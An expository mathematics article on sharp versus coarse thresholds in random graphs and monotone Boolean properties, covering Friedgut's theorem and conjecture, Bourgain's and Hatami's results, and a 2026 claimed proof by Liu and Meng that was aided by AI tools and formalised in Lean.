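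If we grew a thousand such graphs, the proportion containing a triangle would rise smoothly from 10% to 90% as the number of edges grew 2.8-fold. Each graph would still get its first triangle in a single step, but the proportion would rise gradually because that step would come at different times in different graphs.

Examining a graph closely hardly helps to predict when its first triangle will appear. A new edge completes a triangle if it joins the two ends of a two-edge path. In a million-vertex graph at the critical density, such paths connect about 1.3 million of the 500 billion pairs of vertices, so the chance that the next edge completes a triangle is only about 2.6 in a million. The number of these paths is nearly the same in every graph of that density, so a graph about to gain its first triangle looks much like one that will not gain it for another 300,000 edges.

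The number of triangles is more predictable once it is large. At p = 10/n, a graph has about 167 triangles, typically give or take about 13. The total grows fairly steadily with density, even though the density at which the first triangle appears is unpredictable.

When a property has a sharp threshold, the time it appears is predictable. In a large enough graph, the number of vertices is enough to predict, to within 1%, how many edges it will take to connect the graph. The number of edges at which the first triangle appears cannot be predicted this accurately, however large the graph. Both changes look abrupt in a single graph, so an observer would have to grow more graphs to find out how much the timing of each varies. Similarly, a single training run of an AI system does not reveal how much the timing of a new capability varies between runs.

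## Friedgut's theorem: a coarse threshold means a nearly local property

Every local property has a coarse threshold. In 1999 Friedgut proved an approximate converse for graph properties. If a monotone graph property has a coarse threshold, then at some density inside its window it almost coincides with a local property. The theorem is stated in terms of the log-slope, which stays bounded for the property of containing a triangle and grows without limit for connectivity.

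### Three theorems

A minimal graph of a property has the property but loses it if we remove any edge, so the minimal graphs of a local property have a bounded number of edges. Let ‖B‖ be the largest number of edges in any minimal graph of B, and let A △ B be the set of graphs that have exactly one of the properties A and B.

The main result of Friedgut's paper, Theorem 1.1, concerns any monotone graph property A whose log-slope at density p is at most c. For every ε > 0 there is a monotone graph property B with

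‖B‖ ≤ k(ε, c) and μ_p(A △ B) ≤ ε.

So A and B disagree on a random graph with probability at most ε, and the minimal graphs of B have at most k edges, where k depends on ε and c but not on n or p. Each minimal graph is also balanced, which means no subgraph has more edges per vertex than the whole graph.

In effect, B is a list of small graphs, and a graph has property B if it contains at least one of them. Friedgut's survey gives the example of containing a triangle or a cycle of length four. At density c/n, a random graph has on average c³/6 triangles and c⁴/8 four-cycles, so the probability that it contains at least one of either reaches 10% at density 0.74/n and 90% at 1.80/n. The list may change with n. For example, a property could require a triangle when n is even and a complete graph on four vertices when n is odd.

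Theorem 1.2 picks out a single small graph. To plant a graph M means to choose particular vertices, put all the edges of M between them, and draw every other pair at random as before. Suppose the log-slope is at most c and μ_p(A) is between α and 1 − α for some fixed α > 0. Then, for every ε > 0, there is a balanced graph M such that

P(A | M is planted) ≥ 1 − ε.

M has a bounded number of edges, and the average number of copies of M in an ordinary random graph of density p lies between two positive constants. None of these bounds depends on n. For the property of containing a triangle, M is a triangle and the probability is 1.

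Connectivity has no such graph. Suppose we plant any graph with 100 edges in a graph on a million vertices at the critical density. These edges touch at most 200 vertices, and the chance that one of them was isolated is about 0.00014. Planting the edges therefore raises the probability that the larger graph is connected by only about 0.01 percentage points.

Theorem 1.4 restricts where a coarse threshold can occur. It follows from Theorem 1.2 by counting copies of M. If M has v vertices and e edges, its average number of copies is n^v · p^e, up to a constant factor. This number lies between two positive constants, so p must lie between two constant multiples of

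n^(−v/e).

The exponent is a fraction whose denominator is at most the bound on the size of M, so only finitely many exponents are possible. The critical density p_c is within a constant factor of every density in the window, so it is also within a constant factor of n^(−v/e). For a triangle, v = e = 3, so this is 1/n.

### Why the match is approximate

Friedgut shows with a simple example that Theorem 1.1 would be false without the error ε. His example is the property of containing a triangle and having at least log n edges. The minimal graphs with this property must have at least log n edges, so they grow with n and the property is not local.

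Its threshold is still coarse. At the critical density for a triangle, a graph on a million vertices has about 804,000 edges, while log n is about 14. The condition on the number of edges almost never fails, so the probability that the property differs from "contains a triangle" tends to zero. The two properties have the same window in the limit, and planting a triangle makes this one almost certain to hold.

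The easy direction also holds when a local property only approximates A, provided that the same local property does so throughout the window. Suppose that B is a local property with witnesses of at most K edges, and that A and B disagree with probability at most 5% at every density in the window. Then B has probability at most 15% at A's 10% point and at least 85% at A's 90% point. Fleischmann's argument for local properties then shows that A's 90% point is at least (0.85/0.15)^(1/K) times its 10% point, which is a factor of 1.78 when K is 3.

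### From a wide window to a small log-slope

Coarseness is a statement about the whole window, whereas Theorem 1.1 needs a bound on the log-slope at one density. The step between them is short. From the 10% point to the 90% point the probability rises by 0.8, so the average log-slope over the window, measured in log p, is

0.8 / log(90% point ÷ 10% point).

Somewhere in the window, the log-slope is no larger than this average. The average is 0.78 for the triangle, whose window spans a factor of 2.80, and 8.4 for a window that spans a factor of only 1.1. If the threshold is coarse, the factor stays above some fixed number greater than 1 as n grows, so the average stays bounded.

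This bound need not hold at every density in the window. One example is the property of containing a triangle or having more than n edges. As the density rises towards 2/n, the probability of this property climbs gradually to about 74%, almost entirely because of triangles. At 2/n the average number of edges passes n, and the probability jumps to nearly 1. The window runs from 0.86/n to about 2/n, so the threshold is coarse. But at 2/n the log-slope is about 0.1√n, or 105 for a million vertices. Theorem 1.1 gives a local approximation at 1.5/n, where the log-slope is about 1, but no useful one at the jump. A coarse threshold can therefore contain a sudden rise that small structures do not cause.

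### The rational-power test

Theorem 1.4 can prove that a threshold is sharp from its location alone. For example, the critical density for connectivity is about (log n)/n. If this were within constant factors of n^(−x) for some fixed x, the ratio of the two, log n · n^(x−1), would stay between two positive constants. But the ratio tends to zero when x is below 1 and grows without limit when x is 1 or more. No power of n fits, rational or not, so the theorem shows that the threshold for connectivity is sharp without using the number of isolated vertices or the width of the window.

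The test needs a formula that holds as n grows, because at any single size some power of n fits. For a million vertices, (log n)/n is about n^(−0.81), and for a trillion it is about n^(−0.88). The exponent keeps moving towards −1 without staying at any fraction.

Sometimes even a rough estimate of the critical density is enough. Perkins describes a case involving Latin squares, which are n × n arrays filled with n symbols so that no row or column contains a repeat. Suppose each cell has a random list of allowed symbols that includes each symbol with probability p. The critical density is the value of p around which a Latin square using only allowed symbols becomes likely to exist. If p is a little below (log n)/n, some cell almost surely has an empty list, so the critical density is at least of this order. Sah, Sawhney and Simkin proved that it is at most n^(−1+δ) for every fixed δ > 0, once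 n is large enough.

Together these bounds rule out every power of n, because an exponent above −1 would violate the upper bound and an exponent of −1 or below would violate the lower one. Friedgut's method extends to the ingredients here, which are triples of a row, a column and a symbol instead of pairs of vertices, so the threshold had to be sharp. Its order of magnitude was still unknown until Jain and Pham, and independently Keevash, showed that the critical density is of order (log n)/n.

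The test works in only one direction. The property of having more than n edges has a critical density of about 2/n, a constant multiple of a rational power of n, yet its threshold is sharp because the number of edges varies by only about √n. A p_c of order 1/n is compatible with either kind of threshold, so one has to look at the property itself to tell which it has.

### The Fourier expansion at low density

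Friedgut's proof uses a version of Fourier analysis adapted to low densities. For each pair e of vertices, let U_e be the function that equals −√((1 − p)/p) if the pair has an edge and √(p/(1 − p)) if it does not. These values give U_e an average of 0 and an average square of 1. For a thousand vertices at the triangle's critical density, the two values are about −24.9 and 0.04, so an edge's presence counts for much more than its absence. At p = 1/2 they are −1 and 1, which gives the expansion that Kahn, Kalai and Linial used.

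For a graph H on the same n vertices, let U_H be the product of U_e over the edges of H. Let f be the function that equals 1 if a graph has the property and 0 if it lacks it. Then f is a sum over all graphs H,

f = Σ f̂(H) · U_H,

where the coefficient f̂(H) is the average of f · U_H. The weights f̂(H)² of all graphs add up to μ_p(A), and the empty graph has weight μ_p(A)². By symmetry, all copies of H have the same coefficient.

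For the property of containing a triangle, we can work out the weights almost completely. At the critical density, the average number of triangles is λ = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and a graph has no triangle with probability exp(−λ) = 1/2. f is 1 minus a product over all possible triangles T, where the factor for T is 0 if T is present and 1 if it is absent.

The indicator of a single edge is p − √(p(1 − p)) · U_e. Multiplying three of these gives a term in U_T with a coefficient of size about p^(3/2). The other factors are nearly independent of T, and their product averages about 1/2. The coefficient of one triangle in f therefore has size p^(3/2)/2, and its weight is p³/4. For a thousand vertices the coefficient is only 0.00003, but the 166 million possible triangles have a total weight of λ/4, or 0.173.

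The same calculation works for a set of j triangles with no vertices in common. Each set has weight p^(3j)/4, and there are about (n³/6)^j/j! such sets, so their total weight is

(1/4) · λ^j / j!.

| Disjoint triangles | Edges | λ^j / j! | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0.423 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.497 |

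The series sums to exp(λ)/4 = 1/2. The weights of all graphs must also sum to μ_p(A) = 1/2, so the total weight of all other graphs, including single edges, paths and four-cycles, tends to 0. Sets of at most three triangles account for 99.4% of the weight.

### A small log-slope leaves only small graphs

The proof of Theorem 1.1 shows that every property with a bounded log-slope has a similar expansion, with a list of small graphs in place of the triangle. Friedgut's survey sketches the argument in four steps. *Technical note on Friedgut's sharp threshold theorems for non-uniform hypergraphs* (Ryn, 2026) works through the calculations and extends Theorems 1.1 and 1.2 to structures whose edges can join different numbers of vertices.

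The first part of the argument bounds the number of edges in the same way as Kahn, Kalai and Linial did at p = 1/2. The weights of all graphs that contain a pair e add up to p(1 − p) times the influence of e, and summing over all pairs gives

Σ (edges of H) · f̂(H)² = (1 − p) · (log-slope).

If the log-slope is at most c, the graphs with L or more edges therefore have total weight at most c/L. In the triangle example, the left-hand side is 3 · 0.173 + 6 · 0.060 + 9 · 0.014 + … = 1.04, which agrees with the log-slope 3λ · exp(−λ) found by counting decisive edges.

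At p = 1/2, the inequality of Bonami, Beckner and Gross would now show that a few influential ingredients account for nearly all the weight. At low densities the inequality is too weak, because U_e occasionally takes a very large value. On a thousand vertices at the triangle's critical density, the fourth power of U_e averages about 620. The conclusion would also be false at low densities. Containing a triangle has a small log-slope, but no small fixed set of edges comes close to determining it, because a triangle can appear anywhere. Friedgut instead used the symmetry of graphs, which he describes as the main difficulty of the proof.

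### Rare graphs and common graphs carry little weight

A small graph can have substantial weight only if its average number of copies is neither close to zero nor very large. The lower limit is simpler to prove. Since f is never larger than 1, the coefficient f̂(H) is at most the average of |U_H|, which is (2√(p(1 − p)))^|H| for a graph with |H| edges. Ryn deduces that f̂(H)² is at most (4p)^|H|. Summed over all possible positions of H, the total weight is therefore at most 4^|H| times the average number of copies. At the triangle's critical density on a thousand vertices, all the complete graphs on four vertices together have weight at most 0.003, whatever property f describes.

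A graph can have a large average number of copies and still contain a rare part. One example is a complete graph on four vertices together with three separate edges elsewhere. The proof handles such graphs by planting the rare part in a fixed position, expanding the property again with that part present, and comparing the two expansions. The comparison shows that the whole graph has negligible weight if one of its parts is rare enough.

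For the upper bound, let H be a graph in which every subgraph has at least D copies on average. All copies of H have the same coefficient, so H can have substantial weight only if f is correlated with the sum of U_H over all positions of H. We can split this correlation into contributions from individual edges. The contribution of an edge e is the average of a product of two factors. The first is non-zero only when e is decisive, and the second is the sum of U_H over the positions of H that include e.

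A bounded log-slope limits how often edges are decisive. The other factor could still matter if it were often enormous exactly when e is decisive, and Friedgut rules this out by estimating its fourth moment, the average of its fourth power. In that average, a combination of four copies of H contributes only if at least two of the copies cover every edge involved, since an edge covered once averages to zero. There are few enough of these combinations to show that very large values are rare. Adding the contributions of all edges gives

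total weight of H ≤ C / √D,

where C depends on the log-slope and on H. If every part of H becomes more and more common as n grows, the weight tends to zero.

This leaves graphs that combine one part with a bounded average count and one that is very common, such as a triangle and a separate edge. The proof again plants the first part. The log-slope of the new property is still bounded, so the same kind of estimate applies to the remaining part. For structures with edges of several sizes, each with its own density, Ryn could establish this only by assuming that every density is proportional to a rational power of n. Friedgut did not need this assumption for ordinary graphs, because it follows from the existence of a small graph with a bounded average count.

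The graphs that remain after these estimates are called modest. They have a bounded number of edges, an average number of copies between two positive constants, and no rare part. They are also balanced, meaning that no part has more edges per vertex than the whole graph. If a modest graph H has v vertices and e edges, then p is of order n^(−v/e), because the average count of H is bounded above and below by positive constants. A part with v′ vertices and e′ edges then has an average count of order n^(v′ − e′v/e). If the part had more edges per vertex than H, this count would tend to zero and the part would be rare, which the definition of modest rules out.

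At density c/n, the modest graphs are those in which every component contains exactly one cycle. Many other densities have no modest graphs. At p = (log n)/n, a graph on a million vertices has on average about 440 triangles but only 0.13 pairs of triangles that share an edge. On a trillion vertices, the averages are 3,500 and 0.000004. As n grows, every fixed graph becomes either very common or very rare at this density. If the log-slope of connectivity were bounded here, nearly all of the property's weight would be on the empty graph, and the probability that the graph is connected would be close to 0 or 1. That probability tends to 0.37, so the log-slope cannot be bounded.

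### From a sum of waves back to a yes/no property

Dropping every term that does not belong to a modest graph leaves a function g that is close to f on average. Ryn writes the sum of U_H over all positions of H in terms of the numbers of copies of H and its parts, each divided by its average. When a part is very common, this ratio is almost exactly 1. On a million vertices at the triangle's critical density, for example, the number of edges typically varies by 0.1%. Only the counts of modest graphs still vary appreciably, so although g depends on the whole graph, it is nearly determined by which modest graphs are present and how they overlap.

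In the triangle example we can calculate g explicitly. If we keep the terms for at most three disjoint triangles, then in the limit g depends only on the number of triangles.

| Triangles in the graph | Share of graphs | Value of g | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.09 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.87 | 1 |

Rounding g recovers the original property. The approximation is poor for graphs with many triangles (g is about 3.1 when there are six), but fewer than one graph in 10,000 has that many. The general proof also excludes graphs with unusually many copies of a modest graph. These graphs have a small total probability by Markov's inequality, because the average counts are bounded.

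The remaining graphs fall into a finite number of classes according to the combination of modest graphs they contain, which Ryn calls the template of the class. Because g is close to f and almost constant on each class, f must be nearly always 0 or nearly always 1 on most classes. The proof replaces f with its more common value on each class, which at most quadruples the average squared error.

The rounded function might still not be monotone, because a template could have the value 1 while a larger template containing it has the value 0. Another estimate rules this out for templates on which f is nearly constant. If one such template contains another, the larger one is at least as likely to give the property, up to an error that tends to zero. We can therefore define B as the property of containing at least one template with the value 1. B is monotone by construction, its minimal graphs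 have a bounded number of edges, and it differs from A with small probability.

The graph M of Theorem 1.2 is one of these templates, chosen so that the property holds in at least a fraction 1 − ε of its class. The graphs in this class contain M and no further modest graphs. If we plant M and draw all other pairs at random, some of the resulting graphs will contain further modest graphs. Adding edges cannot destroy a monotone property, so the probability after planting is still at least 1 − ε.

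### How large the small graphs may be

The theorem bounds the size of the minimal graphs independently of n, but the bound can be very large. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* gives an explicit bound for all monotone properties, with or without symmetry. The witnesses need at most exp(C(K + 1)²/ε²) ingredients, where C is a constant and K is a measure of influence that is about twice the log-slope when p is small.

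The proof's bound on the size of the witnesses can be far larger than necessary. For the triangle property at its critical density, K is about 2.1. With an error of ε = 10%, the bound is roughly exp(1.4 · 10^14), a number with more than 60 trillion digits, while the true value is 3. The paper leaves open the best possible dependence on K and ε, the number of witnesses on the list, and how hard they are to find.

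The witnesses in a local approximation must get larger as the largest log-slope grows. For example, the property of containing a complete graph on ten vertices has a largest log-slope of 45/2.718, or about 16.6. At the density where this graph appears, every modest graph has at least 45 edges, so any good local approximation needs witnesses with at least 45 edges. In examples of this kind, the required size is about 2.7 times the largest log-slope, while the known upper bound on the size grows like the exponential of the log-slope squared.

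The gap matters for any particular n. A graph on a million vertices has about 500 billion possible edges, so every property of such graphs has witnesses of at most that size, and the explicit bound only becomes informative for vastly larger graphs. Connectivity on a million vertices has a log-slope of about 5 near its threshold. Applied with c = 5, Theorem 1.1 gives a property whose minimal graphs have at most k(ε, 5) edges, but the known bounds allow that number to exceed the 999,999 edges of a spanning tree. The theorem distinguishes connectivity from containing a triangle only as n grows and the log-slope of connectivity passes every fixed c.

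## Coarse thresholds without graph symmetry: Bourgain, Hatami and the 2026 proof

Friedgut's proof depends on the symmetry of graphs. Only five different graphs have three edges and no isolated vertices, so his proof has to consider only a bounded number of small structures. Kalai and Safra suggest that this is the crucial fact. A collection of N ingredients without symmetry has about N³/6 sets of three, and each could have a different effect. Friedgut nevertheless conjectured in 1999 that his theorem holds without symmetry. Jean Bourgain and Hamed Hatami each proved weaker versions before a preprint of September 2026 claimed to prove the full conjecture.

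### When a few named ingredients decide

An earlier theorem of Friedgut's already covers properties without symmetry if the density p stays away from 0 and 1. It concerns juntas, properties that depend on only a bounded number of ingredients, such as a majority vote among three named members of a large electorate. The 10–90% window for this vote runs from 0.196 to 0.804, however many other voters there are.

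Friedgut's junta theorem (1998) applies to monotone properties at densities between z and 1 − z, for some fixed z > 0. If the total influence is at most A, then for every γ > 0 some monotone junta disagrees with the property with probability less than γ. The number of ingredients in the junta depends on A, γ and z but not on N.

The proof uses the same tools as the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial. At most A/δ ingredients have an influence of δ or more, because the influences add up to at most A. The inequality of Bonami, Beckner and Gross then shows that, for small enough δ, the remaining ingredients account for very little of the Fourier weight on small sets.

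When p_c stays away from 0 and 1, a coarse threshold therefore means that a few named ingredients nearly determine the property at some density in the window. This fails when p_c tends to zero, even if we replace the total influence with the log-slope. *A Structure Theorem for Boolean Functions with Small Total Influences* (Hatami, 2010) gives a counterexample at density p = 1/n, the property that at least one of n ingredients is present.

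The probability of this property is about 63%, and its log-slope is about 0.37 for any large n. If n is a million and we look at 100 named ingredients, they are all absent with probability 99.99%, and the property then still has a 63% chance of holding. Our best guess is that it holds, which is wrong 37% of the time. No junta of bounded size does better in the limit. Yet whenever the property holds, a single present ingredient is enough to prove it. At low densities, which ingredients matter depends on the random outcome.

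### Bourgain's theorem

Bourgain's theorem, published as an appendix to Friedgut's 1999 paper, applies to every monotone property at low density. Bal (2013), in *On Sharp Thresholds of Monotone Properties*, works out its constants. Let p be the critical density, and let C be larger than four times the log-slope. If p is small enough in terms of C, there is a set of at most 10C ingredients such that fixing them as present raises the probability of the property from one half to more than

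1/2 + δ/2, where δ = 2^(−O(C²)).

Here O(C²) stands for at most a constant times C². (The factor of four arises because Bal represents the property by the values 1 and −1. His formula relating influence to slope omits it, but it follows from his definitions.)

For the property of containing a triangle, C is about 4.2, so the theorem provides a set of at most 42 edges. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the guaranteed rise in probability would be about three in a million, whereas adding the three edges of a triangle raises the probability from one half to 1.

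Because the log-slope is bounded, sets with more than 10C ingredients have at most a tenth of the Fourier weight. In most outcomes, only a few ingredients belong to small sets with large terms. Bal calculates that terms involving any other ingredient contribute little, as do the rare outcomes with more than M of these prominent ingredients. The rest of the weight must come from at most M^(10C) sets, so the largest of their terms must be substantial on average. M is exponential in C, which is where the C² in the exponent comes from.

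If a term is substantial, knowing the states of at most 10C ingredients noticeably changes the probability of the property. At low density, fixing s ingredients as absent lowers the probability by at most ps, so the change must come from fixing ingredients as present, which raises the probability.

This conclusion is much weaker than an approximation by small witnesses. Consider graphs on n = 1,000,000 vertices at density 2/n, and the property of having more than n edges, where one named edge counts as 5√n = 5,000 edges. The number of edges is typically n give or take about 1,000, so planting the named edge makes the property almost certain. But only two graphs in a million contain that edge. In nearly every graph the property depends on the total number of edges, and its threshold is sharp. We therefore learn little about how a property usually comes about from finding a set that raises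 its probability, even to nearly 1.

### Properties that no small set can sway

*Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) improved Bourgain's bound. If the log-slope is at most K and the probability stays away from 0 and 1, there is a set of on the order of K ingredients that raises the probability by at least e^(−O(K)), compared with Bourgain's e^(−O(K²)).

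A variant of the tribes example shows that their bound has the right form. In this variant, 7,100 ingredients form 710 tribes of ten, and every tribe must have at least one present member. At p = 1/2 the probability of this is almost exactly one half, and the log-slope is about 3.5. Fixing one member as present in each of twenty tribes raises the probability by only one percentage point. Adding a member to each tribe, and enough tribes to keep p_c at one half, raises the log-slope by about 0.35 and halves the effect of fixing one ingredient. The effect therefore shrinks exponentially as the log-slope grows.

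To prove their theorem, Keevash and colleagues proved a version of the Bonami–Beckner–Gross inequality that is useful at low densities. The inequality concerns how noise affects a function, where each ingredient keeps its state with probability ρ and is otherwise redrawn at random. At p = 1/2, the original inequality holds for ρ up to 0.58. At low density, it fails for a function that depends on one ingredient unless ρ is below about p^(1/4). For p = 0.0001 this limit is 0.1, so the noise has to redraw 90% of the ingredients and the original inequality is of little use.

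The functions that cause this problem are those that a small set of ingredients can sway. Keevash and colleagues call the others global, and they prove an inequality for global functions with ρ = 1/5 at every density up to one half. To define "global", they measure the joint effect of a set of ingredients, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. For two ingredients, this generalised influence is the average square of

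f(both present) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither),

where f is 1 if the property holds and 0 otherwise.

A global property must have small generalised influences for all small sets, because small ordinary influences would not be enough. Suppose the ingredients are divided into 6,931 pairs at density 0.01, and the property is that at least one pair is complete. The property has a probability of one half, and each ingredient has an influence of only 0.005, because it matters only if its partner is present. But the generalised influence of each pair is 0.5, so the property is not global.

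With this inequality, an argument like the one at p = 1/2 works. If the log-slope is bounded, most of the weight is on small sets, but the inequality shows that a global property can't have that much weight there. The property therefore isn't global, so some small set has a substantial generalised influence. For a monotone property, this means that fixing some small set as present raises the property's probability.

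The method also applies to properties that are still very rare. Suppose a property has probability μ at density p, and from p up to p_c no set of at most M ingredients can raise its probability above the 0.01 power of its current value. If the current probability is one in a million, this limit is 87%. If μ is at least e^(−M/C) for a certain constant C, then p_c is at most M^C · p. This result gives an upper bound on p_c, whereas Bourgain's theorem describes the property near p_c but rarely helps to locate it.

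### Hatami's pseudo-juntas

In a 2012 *Annals of Mathematics* paper, Hatami approximated the whole property instead of finding one influential set. He replaced juntas with pseudo-juntas, in which the ingredients that matter can vary from one outcome to another.

A pseudo-junta has an activation rule for each set S of ingredients. The rule depends only on the states of the ingredients in S, and it either activates all of them or does nothing. The pseudo-junta's value may depend only on which ingredients are activated and on their states. The average number of activated ingredients must be bounded.

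For the property that at least one of n ingredients is present, the rules can activate every ingredient that is present. At p = 1/n, this activates one ingredient on average, and the property holds exactly when at least one ingredient is active. For triangles, the rules can activate every edge that lies in a triangle. At the critical density, this activates about two edges on average. An ordinary junta is a pseudo-junta whose rules activate the same ingredients every time.

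Hatami measures influence by redrawing an ingredient instead of switching it. The resampling influence is the sum, over all ingredients, of the probability that redrawing one changes whether the property holds. For monotone properties, it equals 2(1 − p) times the log-slope, or about twice the log-slope at low densities. If redrawing an ingredient changes the value of a pseudo-junta, that ingredient must be active before or after the redraw. A pseudo-junta with k active ingredients on average therefore has a resampling influence of at most 2k.

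Hatami's main theorem is an approximate converse. Every property with resampling influence I is within ε of a pseudo-junta that activates on average at most

exp(10^10 · ⌈I⌉² / ε²)

ingredients, where ⌈I⌉ is I rounded up to a whole number. The bound does not depend on n or p, and the property needs neither symmetry nor monotonicity.

The activation rules come from the Fourier expansion. Hatami keeps the substantial terms on small sets and, for each set T, adds up how often the terms for sets containing T are large. T becomes active if this total is large compared with the probability of T's current state. At low density, states with more ingredients present are less likely, so they activate T more easily. Adding an ingredient therefore never deactivates a set when p is at most one half.

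For monotone properties, Hatami deduced that fixing some bounded set of ingredients as present raises the property's probability above 1 − ε. He starts from a bounded active set for which the property almost always holds, given that nothing else is active. Dropping this condition only makes further ingredients more likely to be present, so it can't lower the probability. The result extends Friedgut's Theorem 1.2 to properties without symmetry, but it does not give a balanced structure with a bounded average count.

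This conclusion requires monotonicity. For example, the property that an even number of n ingredients is present has a probability of about 57% at p = 1/n and a resampling influence of at most 2. It is a pseudo-junta, because each present ingredient can activate itself. But fixing any bounded set of ingredients leaves the probability at about 57% or about 43%, so the property has no small witnesses.

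Xu (2019), *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, modifies Hatami's proof to show that influential sets are common. Except with probability ε, an outcome that has the property contains a set of bounded size whose presence raises the property's probability to at least 1 − δ. This excludes cases like the heavily weighted edge, which almost no graph contains. It does not prove Friedgut's conjecture, because some outcomes could contain such a set and still lack the property. When a given set is present, the property fails with probability at most δ, but a random outcome may contain so many of these sets that the failures add up.

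### Why the approximation need not be monotone

Hatami's pseudo-junta groups all outcomes that have the same active ingredients in the same states, and gives each group the property's most common value within it. The pseudo-junta may not be monotone even when the property is.

*Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, the 2026 preprint by Chenghua Liu and Boning Meng, gives an example with three ingredients, a₁, a₂ and b, at density one half. The property is that a₁ or a₂ is present. The only rule activates all three ingredients when b is present. If b is absent, no ingredient is active, so all four combinations of a₁ and a₂ belong to one group. The property holds in three of the four, so the whole group gets the value "yes".

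Now take the outcome in which all three are absent. The approximation gives "yes" for it, but if we add b, all three ingredients become active and the approximation correctly gives "no". Adding an ingredient has destroyed the approximate property. This approximation is wrong one time in eight, while the best monotone one based on the same groups is wrong one time in four. (The activation rule here is an illustration and not one that Hatami's construction would produce at this density.)

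Hatami wrote that Friedgut's conjecture remained open because he did not know how to refine his structure for monotone properties without using symmetry.

### Friedgut's conjecture and the proof by Liu and Meng

Friedgut's Conjecture 1.5, which extends Theorem 1.1 from graphs to arbitrary ingredients, is that every monotone property with a bounded log-slope is close to a local one. Computer scientists call a local property whose witnesses have at most k ingredients a monotone DNF of width k. It is an "or" of conditions, each of which is met when all the ingredients in a particular set of at most k are present.

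Liu and Meng claim a proof for all densities. For p up to one half, the width is at most exp(O((K + 1)²/ε²)), where K is the resampling influence. They make Hatami's approximation monotone and then extract the witnesses from it.

In the first step they follow Hatami's construction and bound two quantities. Each activation rule depends on at most d ingredients, where d is of order (K + 1)/ε. The average total size of the active sets, counting overlapping sets separately, is at most L = exp(O((K + 1)²/ε²)).

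The second step removes the violations of monotonicity one ingredient at a time. Consider two outcomes that differ only in ingredient i. They violate monotonicity if the approximation gives "yes" when i is absent and "no" when it is present. We can repair this by setting both values to "yes" or both to "no". Liu and Meng make one random choice for each ingredient, using "yes" with probability 1 − p and "no" with probability p.

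With these probabilities, the average error does not increase. The table shows the error at p = 0.1 for each way the true property can hold or fail on the two outcomes.

| True property without i, with i | Error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No, yes | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Yes, yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Repairing one ingredient does not create violations for ingredients that are already repaired. Once all of them are repaired, the approximation is monotone regardless of the random choices.

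The new approximation must still depend on only a few active ingredients. Changing two values to "yes" causes no difficulty, because the active ingredients when i is present determine the approximation's value when i is absent. Changing them to "no" is harder, because we then need to know what the approximation's value would be if i were present, and adding i might activate ingredients whose states we have not recorded.

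In the example with three ingredients, changing both values for b to "no" turns the approximation into exactly the property "a₁ or a₂". But when b is absent, we need to know the states of a₁ and a₂ to tell whether that property holds. Liu and Meng therefore evaluate the activation rules as if b were always present, so that all three ingredients are active in every outcome.

In general, they do this for every ingredient that received the "no" repair, and each ingredient receives it with probability p. The activation rules then behave as if the density were 2p − p² instead of p. A rule that examines at most d ingredients becomes at most 2^d times as likely to activate them. The average number of active ingredients therefore stays bounded, and some set of random choices keeps both this number and the error small.

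The third step finds the witnesses. If the monotone approximation gives "yes" for an outcome, it still gives "yes" after all inactive ingredients are removed, because the active sets stay active and removing ingredients can't activate new ones. The active ingredients present in the outcome are therefore a witness by themselves. Their average number is bounded, so there are rarely more of them than a suitable cutoff. Keeping only the witnesses below the cutoff gives the local property.

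Most of the width comes from Hatami's construction. The bound for triangles at an error of 10% has more than 60 trillion digits, and the factor 2^d from the random repairs accounts for only about 36,000 of them.

Densities p above one half need a separate argument. If p is very close to 1, a bounded log-slope means the property is almost certain or almost impossible, so a constant function approximates it well. Otherwise p is bounded away from 0 and 1, and Friedgut's junta theorem gives the approximation.

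Unlike Theorem 1.4 for graphs, the result does not restrict where a coarse threshold can occur. Without symmetry, a property can require at least one of m named ingredients, for any m. Such a property has a coarse threshold, with a critical density of about 0.69/m. If m = n/log n, the critical density is of order (log n)/n, the same order as for connectivity. The location of a threshold is therefore no longer enough to prove that it is sharp.

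### The role of AI models and the formal check

Liu and Meng report that they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work through the literature and explore proof strategies. They write that its main contribution was the suggestion to choose the repairs at random. GPT-6 Astra helped them revise the text and complete a formalisation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. They state that they independently checked all claims and proofs and take responsibility for them.

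The formalisation covers Liu and Meng's proofs of the width bound and of Friedgut's conjecture. This makes a faulty step unlikely, provided that the formal statements match the intended theorems. They do not specify whether the formalisation also covers the older theorems they rely on or assumes them. The paper is a preprint, and Liu and Meng did both the manual check and the formalisation themselves.

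### When every ingredient has to be present

Liu and Meng also describe a case in which small resampling influence does not imply small witnesses. In their example, the density is p = 1 − 1/n and the property holds exactly when all n ingredients are present. A task that fails if any of its n steps fails has this form.

The probability is p^n, or about 37%, and the resampling influence tends to 0.74. But any given ten of a thousand ingredients are all present with probability 99%. A local property with bounded witnesses would therefore hold almost always, or never if its list of witnesses were empty, so it can't closely approximate a property that holds 37% of the time.

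This does not contradict Friedgut's conjecture, because the log-slope, n · p^n, grows without limit as the number of ingredients increases. For a thousand ingredients it is about 368. The resampling influence stays small only because redrawing an ingredient at this density almost always leaves it present.

Whether the threshold counts as sharp depends on how we measure the density. Measured by p, it is sharp, because the 10–90% window is about 2.2/n wide and p_c is close to 1, so their ratio tends to zero. Measured by the failure rate 1 − p, it is coarse, because that rate must fall from about 2.3/n to 0.105/n, a factor of 22. It is also coarse under Kalai and Safra's definition, which divides the window by the smaller of p_c and 1 − p_c.

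### Simple circuits and wide windows

A local property can be described simply, as an "or" of short "and" conditions. Kalai and Safra observe more generally that properties of very low computational complexity have "rather coarse" thresholds. They mean properties that can be computed by circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a bounded number of layers and a number of gates that is at most a power of N.

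This follows from work by Håstad, by Boppana, and by Linial, Mansour and Nisan. If such a circuit computes a property, the property's total influence at p = 1/2 is at most a fixed power of log N, so the window near that density can't shrink faster than some power of 1/log N. A majority vote has a window of order 1/√N, so no such circuit can compute it when N is large.

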